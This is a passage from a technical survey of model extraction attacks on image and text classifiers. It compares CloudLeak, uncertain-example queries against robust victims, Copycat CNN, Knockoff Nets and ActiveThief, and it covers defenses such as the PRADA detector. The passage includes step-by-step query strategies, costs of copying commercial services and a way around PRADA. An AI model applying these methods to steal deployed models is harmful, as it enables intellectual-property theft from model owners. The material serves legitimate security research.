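FeatureFool beat clean queries in all twelve comparisons, by 6 to 22 percentage points, and the largest budgets cost no more than $7.65. The results only partly support Yu and colleagues' claim that the advantage of adversarial queries shrinks as the number of queries grows. Between the medium and large budgets, the gap fell from 22 points to 6 for traffic signs and from 22 to 13 for emotions, but it grew slightly for flowers and offensive images. The gap must eventually shrink if both copies approach the victim's accuracy, but these budgets were too small to show how many queries that takes.

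The type of adversarial example made a large difference. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step, beat clean queries by only 2 to 4 points at the large budgets. Carlini and Wagner's method, which lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong answer should be, gained 5 to 14 points and sometimes did slightly better than FeatureFool. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to control over that confidence, which keeps the queries near the boundary. They also warn that large alterations degrade the training set and make the copy less accurate.

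The size of the gain is uncertain. Yu and colleagues repeated the flower experiment on a Google service with the same dataset and 2,550 queries. FeatureFool again reached 88.1%, but clean queries reached only 60.1%, compared with 79.2% on the Microsoft service. The two victim models were almost equally accurate, so it is unclear why clean queries did 19 points worse on Google, and that drop accounts for most of FeatureFool's apparent advantage there.

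CloudLeak also uses a separate photograph for each altered query, so it doesn't reduce the number of real images the attacker needs. The experiment shows that altering a relevant photograph can make its label more useful. It doesn't show that many alterations of a few photographs can replace a large pool of photographs, which is what Juuti and colleagues tested.

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) argue in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* that attacks that mostly query regions where the victim is confident need many queries and still produce less accurate copies, whose adversarial examples transfer less well.

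### Copying a model that resists adversarial examples

Adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool by adding correctly labeled adversarial examples to its training data. The resulting model is called robust because small changes to an image are less likely to change its answer. An attacker may want the copy to be robust too, since training a robust model takes more data and computing power than ordinary training.

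Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy. They used only clean queries and soft labels. To copy victims that recognize house numbers, they used unrelated ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinarily trained victim was 57.2% accurate, while copies of eight adversarially trained victims were between 59.4% and 65.4% accurate. With 50,000 queries, the advantage nearly disappeared. The ordinary victim's copy reached 84.3%, and the others ranged from 84.1% to 86.8%, with one less accurate than the ordinary victim's copy.

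A plausible explanation is that a robust victim's answers vary more smoothly from one image to the next, so each answer is a better guide to those nearby. Differences in the victims' accuracy cannot explain much of the gap, because all of them had about 96% accuracy on ordinary house numbers.

Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of robust victims were about as resistant to adversarial examples as the victims were. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clean queries. Their victim was a robust classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker had 5,000 images from the same source, received hard labels and started from a pre-trained copy.

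They compared clean queries, Jacobian-based augmentation and a new kind of query they call an uncertain example. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the copy still labels correctly after an attack alters them. The figures here are for AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, which was allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Queries | Accuracy, end of training | Fidelity, end of training | Robust accuracy, most robust copy during training | Robust accuracy, end of training |
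|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.1% | 81.6% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial (Jacobian-based) | 64.0% | 71.4% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Uncertain | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.2% | 29.1% |

Clean queries gave the most accurate copy but almost no robustness. When the victim labels a photograph "dog", the copy learns to give that photograph the same label, but not necessarily to keep that label when every pixel changes slightly. A network can therefore fit all the clean answers and still be very easy to fool. Even when the victim returned its logits, which carry more information than a label, clean queries produced a copy with 75.8% accuracy and 0.4% robust accuracy.

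Adversarial queries supply some of the missing information, because a robust victim often still labels a slightly altered image of a dog "dog". Training on those answers makes the copy more stable around each image. But the copy in this experiment lost 10 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to strong, stable patterns in adversarial examples that go with very high confidence in one class. A copy that relies on such patterns is harder to fool but makes less use of finer cues that help with clean images. It also overfits, resisting the altered images in its training set well while becoming less resistant to new ones. That would explain the fall from 15.4% to 12.1% during training.

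The uncertain examples are meant to lie near the boundary without strongly resembling any one class. Li and colleagues call an input $x$ a $\delta$-uncertain example for a model $M$ if

$$\max_k p_k(x) - \min_k p_k(x) \le \delta ,$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that $M$ gives to class $k$. With ten classes, the ideal case is 10% for each. The attacker adds a little noise to a real image and then adjusts its pixels, within a fixed limit, until the copy's probabilities are as close to equal as possible. The victim labels the result, and the copy trains on that label. Since the copy had no preference at that point, the victim's answer shows which side of the boundary the point belongs on.

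This worked best overall. Compared with clean queries, it gave slightly higher fidelity and far more robustness, and lost less than 3 points of accuracy. The comparison is not quite even. Both methods start from 5,000 source images, but the new one makes a fresh version of each image on every pass through the set, so it can use many more queries than a method that sends each clean image once. Part of the gain comes from ordinary data augmentation, where the photographs are randomly transformed before use. Without it, the robust accuracy of the best copy fell from 29.2% to 21.0%.

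Li and colleagues also tried copying the victim with clean queries first and then applying adversarial training to the copy. This still reduced accuracy and led to overfitting, probably because 5,000 images are too few for adversarial training. CloudLeak's queries gave almost the same accuracy and robustness as clean ones. Li and colleagues explain that alterations prepared in advance on a local model had little effect on this victim, so the altered images behaved much like clean images. The gains that Yu and colleagues reported on commercial services therefore may not carry over to robust victims.

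Khaled and colleagues probably disagree with Li and colleagues because the two groups tested robustness differently. Khaled and colleagues explain their result by saying that adversarial examples crafted to evade the victim fool the copies less, which suggests that they built the test examples on the victims. A copy may resist an attack designed for another network and still fail against one designed for itself. Li and colleagues attacked the copies, which is the harder test and the relevant one if outsiders can probe the copy once the attacker deploys it. The victims also differed, since Khaled and colleagues retrained theirs on a set of adversarial examples prepared beforehand, while Li and colleagues used a method that makes new ones throughout training.

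Uncertain examples have a possible weakness of their own. They aim for the junction where all classes meet, while most of the boundary separates only two or a few classes. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) makes this objection and proposes high-entropy examples instead, using the update

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(C(x^t))\big).$$

Here $C(x^t)$ is the copy's full list of probabilities, $\alpha$ is the step size and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Using entropy is meant to collect points from more of the boundary, including places where the copy gives similar probabilities to only a few classes. But entropy is also highest when all classes are equally likely, so both methods have the same ideal end point. Any difference between them must come from the path the search takes and where it stops.

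### Detecting altered queries

The victim model's owner may be able to detect queries made by altering earlier ones. In the method of Papernot and colleagues, each new image lies about one step of size $\lambda$ from the image it came from. An owner who compares a customer's queries with one another may notice this distance recurring.

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, works on this principle. For each new query $x_i$ it finds the closest earlier query to which the victim gave the same label:

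$$d_{\min}(x_i) = \min_{j < i,\; V(x_j) = V(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2 .$$

To save memory, the detector measures the distance from each new query to only a selection of the earlier ones. It then checks whether the collected distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Distances between independently chosen natural images tend to do so, while altered images add sharp spikes. If the fit is too poor, the detector raises an alarm, without having to judge whether any single image is suspicious.

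On the digit classifier, the detector detected the method of Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries, of which the first 100 were the clean seeds. On the traffic sign classifier, it detected the method after 430 queries, just as the attack moved from seeds to altered images. It detected the line search of Tramèr and colleagues only after 5,000 to 5,600 queries, because that attack begins with about 5,000 independent noise inputs.

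An attacker who draws clean photographs at random from a fixed pool does not create these spikes, because the distances between queries depend on how the pictures differ rather than on a step size. Juuti and colleagues simulated honest customers the same way, by drawing 6,000 images at random from a dataset and sending them one after another. With suitable thresholds, these customers set off no alarms, whether the images came from the victim's own data source or from another collection of digits or signs. Images of pure noise also set off no alarms. The detector cannot tell such a customer from an attacker who sends the same pictures and trains a copy on the answers.

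Clean images can still cause false alarms if many of them are nearly identical. When Juuti and colleagues simulated a car photographing the same sign 30 times as it approached, the distances no longer followed the bell curve, and the stricter threshold produced many false alarms. The detector needed that threshold to catch their own attack with larger steps on traffic signs, because the attack's distances happened to resemble those between natural photographs. The detector also examines each customer separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several accounts. Li and colleagues found that the detector eventually recognized their uncertain examples, but caught none of them when the attacker first applied random data augmentation to the photographs.

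## Random photographs as queries: Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets

Sending ordinary photographs drawn at random from a pool is about the simplest attack, because it doesn't need gradients or a partly trained copy. It does need photographs, which an attacker could do without if noise worked equally well.

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) queried an MNIST digit classifier with uniform noise. The victim gave soft labels, the copy had the same design, and the attacker could send 50,000 queries. The copy learned to match the victim's answers to the noise but did no better than guessing on real digits. The victim had put most of the noise images in a single class, so the copy learned to put everything in that class. With 300 real digits, which the attacker also shifted slightly to make more training images,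 the copy reached 97% fidelity. With hard labels, it reached 96% with 19,200 real digits.

Other kinds of noise can do much better. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, also attacked an MNIST classifier using soft labels, and their attacker knew its architecture. Uniform noise gave a copy with 11.7% accuracy. Noise in which each pixel was black or white with equal probability gave 76.6%. The best copy reached 98.0%, against the victim's 99.0%. It was trained on noise from the Ising model, a model from physics in which neighboring pixels depend on one another, as they do in real images.

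This success did not extend far beyond digits. Using 600,000 images of independent black and white pixels, Roberts and colleagues trained copies that were 95.9% accurate on digits, 75.3% on small pictures of clothing and 10.5% on pictures of letters. The victim's accuracy on letters was 88.6%. Tramèr and colleagues had copied small models by querying them with random feature values, but Orekondy and colleagues report that this approach produced copies with chance-level accuracy on larger photographs.

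### Copycat CNN

Correia-Silva and colleagues queried the victim with real photographs instead of noise. They sent all 3,420,662 pictures in their unrelated pool, about 3.3 million from ImageNet collections and the rest from Microsoft COCO. The victim returned hard labels. Each copy had the same standard 16-layer design as the victim and started from a pre-trained network.

The researchers trained three of the victim models themselves, one to recognize facial expressions, one to recognize everyday objects (nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes) and one to recognize pedestrian crosswalks in satellite images. The fourth victim was a commercial Microsoft service that identifies emotions in faces. For each task, the researchers also had a smaller set of problem-domain images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

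| Training data for the copy | Expressions | Objects | Crosswalks | Microsoft service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% | 35.1% |
| Problem-domain images, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% | not tested |
| Problem-domain images, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 35.4% |
| Unrelated images, victim's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 34.1% |
| Unrelated, then problem-domain images, victim's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 34.8% |

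On the first three tasks, copies trained only on unrelated images had at least 93.7% of the victim's accuracy, and adding problem-domain images raised that minimum to 98.6%. The copy of the Microsoft service had 97.3% of the service's accuracy, but the service labeled only about a third of the test faces correctly. Correia-Silva and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity, so the copy may have been right about different faces than the service was.

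The results show that unrelated photographs can work, but not that they work as well as relevant ones. For the Microsoft service, the problem-domain set had 65,660 images, which cost \$6.57 and took under two hours to label. The unrelated set was 52 times as large, at 3.4 million images, and labeling it cost \$342.07 and took almost four days. The researchers' procedure makes 66 altered versions of each picture, so the smaller set apparently came from only 980 photographs. It still gave a slightly more accurate copy than the unrelated set did, both for the service and for the researchers' own expression classifier.

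Unrelated images did clearly better only on object classification, by 4 points. Some of these images were in fact related to the task, since ImageNet has many pictures of the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The gain could have come from this overlap, the larger number of queries, or both.

### Knockoff Nets and its pools

Orekondy and colleagues used far fewer queries and compared random sampling with a policy that learns which pictures to send. Besides the bird classifier, they copied three victims, which sorted photographs into 256 kinds of object, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five stages of diabetic eye disease. All four victims gave soft labels. The victims and copies were all ResNet-34s, a common type of 34-layer network, pre-trained on ImageNet.

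The attacker had a choice of three pools:

- ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories.
- A selection of about 550,000 pictures from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo site Flickr, in 600 categories.
- A combined pool of 2.2 million pictures, made up of both collections and the training images of all four victims.

The first two pools shared over 40% of the object classifier's classes but almost none of the bird species and no stages of eye disease. The bird count excludes broader categories such as ImageNet's "hummingbird", which doesn't distinguish between the victim's three hummingbird species. Both pools therefore contain birds, even though the attacker has no examples of most of the species.

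With 60,000 random queries from ImageNet or OpenImages, the copies reached 81% to 96% of their victims' accuracy. The bird classifier was 76.5% accurate, and the copy made with ImageNet pictures was 68.0% accurate. That copy did well even on species missing from the query pool. A copy made with the victim's own training set of roughly 6,000 photographs was 70.3% accurate, slightly better than the one made with ten times as many ImageNet pictures.

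Orekondy and colleagues tested random sampling on a commercial service that describes faces, drawing their queries from two pools of face photographs. The copies had 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, for about \$30 in fees. The service returns nothing useful for a picture without a face, so this is evidence about random sampling from problem-domain data.

### A policy that learns what to send

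The learned policy is meant to learn which parts of the pool are more useful, using only the victim's answers. Unlike random sampling, it needs a label for every picture in the pool. The labels can be ImageNet's categories and need not match the victim's classes.

1. The attacker arranges the labels in a tree, with broad groups such as animals above specific labels such as "ostrich". Every branch has a score, $H$.
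2. Starting at the top, the policy picks a branch at random, favoring those with high scores, and repeats this until it reaches a specific label. The probability of choosing branch $z$ is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}} .$$

3. The attacker sends the victim four pictures with that label and trains the copy on the answers.
4. The attacker works out a reward, $r$, from the answers and compares it with the recent average, $\bar r$.
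5. If the reward is above average, the chosen branches become more likely in future. If it is below average, they become less likely.

The last step uses a standard method called the gradient bandit algorithm. For the chosen branch $z$ and each alternative $z'$, it makes the changes

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha (r - \bar r)\big(1 - \pi(z)\big), \qquad H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha (r - \bar r)\,\pi(z').$$

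The published formula has a plus sign in the second update, presumably a misprint, because a plus sign would also raise the scores of the alternatives whenever the chosen branch did well. The step size $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn that label, so the scores settle over time.

Suppose there are only three labels, "bird", "dog" and "truck", each with a score of 0 and so a probability of one third. The policy draws "bird" and gets a reward of 0.8, which is 0.5 above the recent average of 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the score for "bird" rises by $0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.33$ and the other two fall by $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.17$. The probability of drawing "bird" is now about 45%, and the probability of drawing each of the others is about 27%.

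Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards.

- Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. An answer of 0.55 for sparrow and 0.40 for finch earns 0.15, and an answer of 0.95 and 0.02 earns 0.93.
- Diversity is $\sum_k \max(0,\, \bar p_{t,k} - \bar p_{t-\Delta,k})$, where $\bar p_{t,k}$ is the average probability of class $k$ at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. It rewards pictures that bring in classes the victim has rarely named so far, so that the policy does not keep drawing the same label.
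- Loss is the same cross-entropy loss that the attacker uses in training, which is high when the copy does not yet give the victim's answer.

Rewarding certainty is the opposite of what boundary-seeking attacks do. When all the candidates are pictures of birds, an uncertain answer may mean that the picture is close to the boundary between two species. In a mixed pool, it more often means that the picture has nothing to do with birds. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding uncertainty, which is common in active learning, but it did worse than rewarding certainty.

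### Where the policy helped

The table gives the accuracy of the copy after 60,000 queries, first with random sampling and then with the learned policy. The policy used only the certainty reward for the combined pool and all three rewards for the other two pools.

| Pool | Objects (victim 78.8%) | Birds (76.5%) | Indoor scenes (74.9%) | Eye disease (58.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 76.6%, 82.7% | 68.3%, 74.7% | 68.3%, 76.3% | 48.9%, 48.3% |
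| ImageNet | 75.4%, 76.2% | 68.0%, 69.7% | 66.5%, 69.9% | 47.7%, 44.6% |
| OpenImages | 73.6%, 74.2% | 65.6%, 70.1% | 69.9%, 70.2% | 47.0%, 47.7% |

With the combined pool, the policy gained 6 to 8 points on three of the four tasks. On birds, it needed only 10,000 queries to match random sampling with 60,000. But this pool contains the victim's own training images, and the policy finds them easily because a network's predictions tend to be most confident on pictures it was trained on. A random draw of 60,000 pictures would include only about 160 of the 6,000 bird photographs. The policy selected the bird photographs first and, once they had run out, related pictures such as ostriches. Much of its advantage therefore comes from finding in-distribution data, which a real attacker's pool may not contain.

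The gains were much smaller when the pool did not include the training images. On objects, birds and indoor scenes, the policy added 0.3 to 4.5 points, about 2 on average. The best case was birds with OpenImages, where the policy reached 57% accuracy with two thirds of the queries that random sampling needed. In a separate comparison of rewards on these pools, Orekondy and colleagues found that every reward gave little or no improvement over random sampling.

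The policy did worse than random sampling against the eye disease classifier with two of the three pools. This contradicts the paper's statement that the policy improved accuracy consistently for every victim. The classifier gave confident answers to all kinds of pictures, so the certainty reward did not distinguish retina images from unrelated ones, such as pictures of trucks. The policy was also of no use against the commercial face service, because the attacker had no suitable labels for the face photographs.

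Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, re-ran the policy on the object, bird and indoor scene classifiers. With no official code available, they wrote their own version, using a flat list of labels instead of the tree, and they report performance similar to the original. This is a little surprising, because Orekondy and colleagues had found that a flat list needed twice as many queries to reach 50% accuracy on birds. But Orekondy and colleagues measured this with the combined pool, while Shafran and colleagues used ImageNet for their additional queries. Even the full policy gains little with ImageNet, so removing the tree can do less harm there.

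Later researchers have often kept the Knockoff Nets image pool but dropped its adaptive policy for choosing queries. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, a study of defenses, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) use Knockoff Nets with randomly ordered queries as the standard attack. They consider it among the strongest available, and they avoid adaptive queries because an unusual sequence could reveal the attacker.

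### Tests under weaker assumptions

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the random version of the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each category. They confirmed the results for objects and birds, where the copies had 97% and 91% of the victims' accuracy, but the copy of their eye disease classifier had only 75% of its victim's accuracy. They also copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the copy was 88.2% accurate and the original 94.6%, and a traffic sign classifier, where the copy was 94.8% accurate and the original 98.1%.

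They then changed the conditions to be less favorable to the attacker, beginning with the form of the answer.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

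The soft-label copies in this comparison are mostly less accurate than those in the first experiment. The hard-label accuracy of 53.6% on CIFAR-10 should therefore be compared with 71.1%, a loss of 17.5 points, rather than with the earlier 88.2%. Atli and colleagues link the loss from hard labels to the number of classes. The results for objects and birds fit this pattern, but traffic signs lost less than a point despite having four times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

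Orekondy and colleagues had found a milder effect on their own object classifier, where hard labels left the copy with 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with soft ones. Returning the probabilities of the top two classes raised this to 91%, and rounding all probabilities to two decimals lowered accuracy by only 1%. An attacker may be able to make up for hard labels with more queries. Copycat CNN reached 94.0% on nine of the CIFAR-10 classes with hard labels alone, but it used 34 times as many pictures as Atli and colleagues did.

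How the victim was trained also mattered. In the experiments so far, victim and copy had both started from networks pre-trained on public photographs. Atli and colleagues also trained two smaller victims from scratch, as some companies might. The copy of the traffic sign classifier had 54.5% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the victim, and the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier had 61.4%, compared with 84.5%. Using a different design for the copy changed its accuracy by only a few points.

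The choice of pool could ruin the attack. When Atli and colleagues sent the other four victims only retina scans, the copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate. A large collection of real images is therefore not enough. The training set had 85,000 retina scans, but they all look much alike.

A defender can also recognize unrelated pictures more easily than relevant ones. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to distinguish the victim's kind of data from ImageNet pictures. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the attacker's queries and wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate ones. It was right 99% of the time for both traffic signs and retina scans. It was close to useless for the object classifier, whose legitimate inputs look like ImageNet pictures. The filter relies on honest customers sending only pictures that resemble the training data, and it cannot stop an attacker who also sends such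 pictures.

### Why unrelated photographs carry information

It may still seem odd that a picture of a kitchen can teach a copy about sparrows. An image network works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of features, $h(x)$, which respond to things like textures, colors and shapes. The last layer gives each class $k$ a score, $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, by weighting the same features differently. With soft labels, the attacker can calculate the difference between any two scores from the victim's probabilities:

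$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_j} = (w_k - w_j) \cdot h(x) + (b_k - b_j).$$

If, as a simplification, the copy already computes exactly the same features as the victim, each answer gives a set of linear equations for the unknown weights, as in the attack on logistic regression by Tramèr and colleagues. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so 513 pictures would be enough to find the differences in weights between every pair of classes. The pictures could show anything, as long as their features differ enough to make the equations independent. For example, a photograph of a kitchen contains brown patches, stripes and curved edges, so if the victim gives one sparrow species a slightly higher probability than another, the difference is evidence of how it weights those features.

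The same reasoning explains several of the failures. A hard label shows only that one score is higher than the rest, so it gives an inequality instead of an equation. Images of uniform noise all have nearly the same texture, as do retina scans, so the equations from either set are largely redundant. Copying should also be harder when the victim's features differ from the copy's, which may be why the victims that Atli and colleagues trained from scratch resisted copying better.

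Shared features cannot be the whole explanation, because a copy can learn from unrelated pictures without pre-training. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained copies from random starting weights on the soft labels of larger networks. They used up to 50,000 images from each of several sources, including abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs called shaders. For the second row, they removed every ImageNet category that overlapped with the task.

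| Images used to train the copy | CIFAR-10 (original model 95.5%) | Pet breeds (91.4%) | Aircraft models (91.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's training data | 96.0% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet without the task's classes | 94.7% | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| Photographs of food | 93.2% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Shader patterns | 94.0% | 72.6% | 69.2% |
| Noise | 69.2% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Almost any varied set of images worked for the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10. Telling pet breeds or aircraft apart depends on finer features, which apparently matter less in images of food and abstract patterns. Narrow collections did badly on CIFAR-10 too, where photographs of pets gave a copy with only 30.9% accuracy.

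An attacker could not easily match these figures. Frank and Davis owned the original models. They altered the images at random on each of 400 passes through the data and had the original model label every new version, which required as many as 20 million answers. Orekondy and colleagues give a typical price of \$1 to \$2 per thousand queries, so 20 million answers would cost at least \$20,000.

The pictures also have to be varied in a way that draws varied answers from the victim. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak and Mopuri, 2020) found that unrelated data worked surprisingly well when the original model's answers were spread evenly over its classes. Atli and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The victim labeled few ImageNet pictures "deer" or "horse", and the copy fell furthest behind the victim on those two classes.

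Balance is not enough by itself, however. Of the four victims that Roberts and colleagues attacked with noise, the letter classifier had the most evenly spread predictions, but its copy was the only one that failed completely. Balance is also not worth pursuing if it means discarding too many pictures. When Correia-Silva and colleagues tried to even out the classes this way, they had to discard more than 40% of their pictures and got no benefit.

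Copying a network with random photographs relies on the victim classifying unfamiliar pictures by roughly the same rules as familiar ones. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, whose boundary is the line $y = \alpha x$ for $x$ between 20 and 80, the only range the attacker cares about. If the same line continues outside that range, queries from outside reveal $\alpha$ just as well as queries from inside, and two points are enough. If the boundary bends at 20 and at 80, the attacker has five unknowns and needs at least six points. With two more bends, the attacker needs at least ten. The extra queries don't help the attacker learn the boundary between 20 and 80, but an attacker who doesn't know where the relevant range lies can't leave them out.

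## Choosing from a pool of public data: ActiveThief and active learning

An attacker whose pool is larger than the query budget has to choose which inputs to send. The learned policy in Knockoff Nets relied on category labels for this, but pictures gathered from the web usually have none. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) doesn't need category labels. It uses pool-based active learning, in which the attacker ranks the unsent inputs with the partly trained copy and sends only those at the top.

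### The loop

1. The attacker draws a small seed set from the pool at random and sends it to the victim.
2. The attacker trains a first copy on the answers.
3. The attacker runs the copy on every input left in the pool. This uses no queries, and it gives a full list of probabilities for each input even if the victim returns only hard labels.
4. The attacker turns each list into a score using a selection rule, and sends the batch with the best scores.
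5. The attacker adds the new answers to the old ones, trains a new copy from scratch and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 20,000 queries, Pal and colleagues used 4,000 on random inputs for checking the copy during training, 2,000 on a random seed set and 1,400 on each of ten batches. So 30% of the queries are random even in an "active" attack.

### Rules for scoring the pool

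Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the copy gives to class $k$ for input $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the whole list. The entropy rule favors inputs whose probabilities are spread most evenly, which means those with the highest

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x).$$

The margin rule looks only at the two most likely classes and favors inputs with the smallest gap between them:

$$M(x) = p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x).$$

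Pal and colleagues did not test the margin rule, but several later studies did.

Greedy k-center ignores uncertainty and aims for variety. If $S$ is the set of inputs already sent and $U$ is the rest of the pool, the next query is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \; \min_{s \in S} \; \lVert p(x) - p(s) \rVert^2 .$$

For each unsent input, the attacker finds the nearest sent input, then picks the unsent input whose nearest neighbor is farthest away. That input joins $S$, and the attacker repeats this until the batch is full. Pal and colleagues measured distance between lists of probabilities, not between images. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) supports this choice. In its tests with random forests, a simpler kind of classifier, greedy k-center worked better on predicted probabilities than on raw input features, and best on probabilities weighted by entropy.

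The remaining rule uses DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples, to estimate how far each input lies from the copy's decision boundary. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the copy's label. DeepFool repeatedly adds

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

to the image until the sign changes. If $f$ were linear, a single step would land exactly on the boundary. The attacker records the squared distance between the original image and the altered one, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and picks the images with the smallest values. The altered images never leave the attacker's computer. The victim receives only the clean originals, unlike in the attacks that use adversarial examples as queries.

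Pal and colleagues also combined the DeepFool and k-center rules. The attacker first uses DeepFool to shortlist the images closest to the boundary, taking as many images as the whole query budget, and then uses k-center to choose a varied batch from the shortlist. Oliynyk and colleagues used a slightly modified version in their 2025 experiments.

### An example with four photographs

Suppose the victim model distinguishes three kinds of bird, and the attacker has sent it one photograph so far. The copy gives that photograph probabilities of 0.90 for sparrow, 0.06 for finch and 0.04 for wren. Four photographs remain, and the attacker can send only two of them.

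| Photograph | Sparrow | Finch | Wren | Entropy | Margin | Squared distance to the sent photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 1.60 |

The attacker sends A and B when selecting by entropy, and A and C when selecting by margin. C has a small margin because the copy gives sparrow and finch similar probabilities, even though it gives wren almost none.

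With k-center, the attacker sends D first because it is by far the farthest from the photograph already sent. The other three are closer to that photograph than to D, so their distances to the nearest sent photograph don't change, and A comes next. An attacker using entropy would send D last because it has the lowest entropy. But the copy has not classified any photograph sent so far as a wren, so no direct evidence supports its 95% confidence that D is one. If the victim labels D "finch", the attacker has found a serious mistake that the entropy rule would have left uncorrected.

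### What ActiveThief found

Pal and colleagues tested the rules on three image classifiers and three text classifiers. The image classifiers recognized handwritten digits, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and traffic signs. Two of the text classifiers judged whether text was positive or negative, one for short statements from film reviews and the other for full IMDB reviews, and the third sorted news by topic. The image pool held 100,000 downsized ImageNet pictures, and the text pool held about 80,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The victim returned hard labels, and the copy had the same design as the victim.

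The table gives the copy's fidelity with 10,000 queries, followed by its fidelity with 30,000.

| Victim | Random | Entropy | k-center | DeepFool | DeepFool, then k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6%, 97.4% | 94.6%, 97.4% | 95.8%, 98.0% | 95.8%, 97.8% | 95.4%, 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8%, 76.8% | 63.4%, 76.8% | 64.2%, 78.3% | 62.5%, 77.0% | 61.5%, 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7%, 83.8% | 67.3%, 85.5% | 70.9%, 85.9% | 72.7%, 84.0% | 70.8%, 86.7% |
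| Film statements | 76.5%, 82.4% | 77.2%, 83.5% | 77.1%, 84.0% | not tested | not tested |
| IMDB reviews | 71.7%, 79.2% | 73.5%, 82.2% | 77.7%, 82.9% | not tested | not tested |
| News topics | 74.5%, 84.2% | 75.5%, 87.0% | 75.9%, 86.0% | not tested | not tested |

Pal and colleagues also tested query budgets of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. Averaged over all five budgets, k-center beat random sampling by 1.8 percentage points on images and 2.1 on text. The entropy rule gained 1.9 points on text but only 0.4 on images, and DeepFool gained 1.3 on images. They prefer the combination for images because it came first more often than any other rule, but its average gain was 1.8 points, the same as for k-center alone.

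A gain of this size can save a useful number of queries. On traffic signs, k-center with 20,000 queries nearly matched random sampling with 30,000. The saving was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where 20,000 k-center queries did about as well as 22,000 random ones.

In the 15 image experiments, random sampling beat the entropy rule six times, DeepFool and the combination twice each, and k-center once. In the 15 text experiments, it beat entropy and k-center once each. Pal and colleagues stress that random sampling did not beat all the other rules on any dataset. This is a weak test of the rules, because an attacker has to commit to one beforehand. On CIFAR-10, random sampling beat three of the four rules with both 10,000 and 25,000 queries, and the one rule that beat it was different each time.

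Some of the differences may also be due to chance. On IMDB reviews, random sampling gave 78.8% fidelity with 15,000 queries, 74.7% with 20,000 and 80.7% with 25,000. Extra queries should not make a copy 4 points worse, so a gap of 2 points on this task means little by itself.

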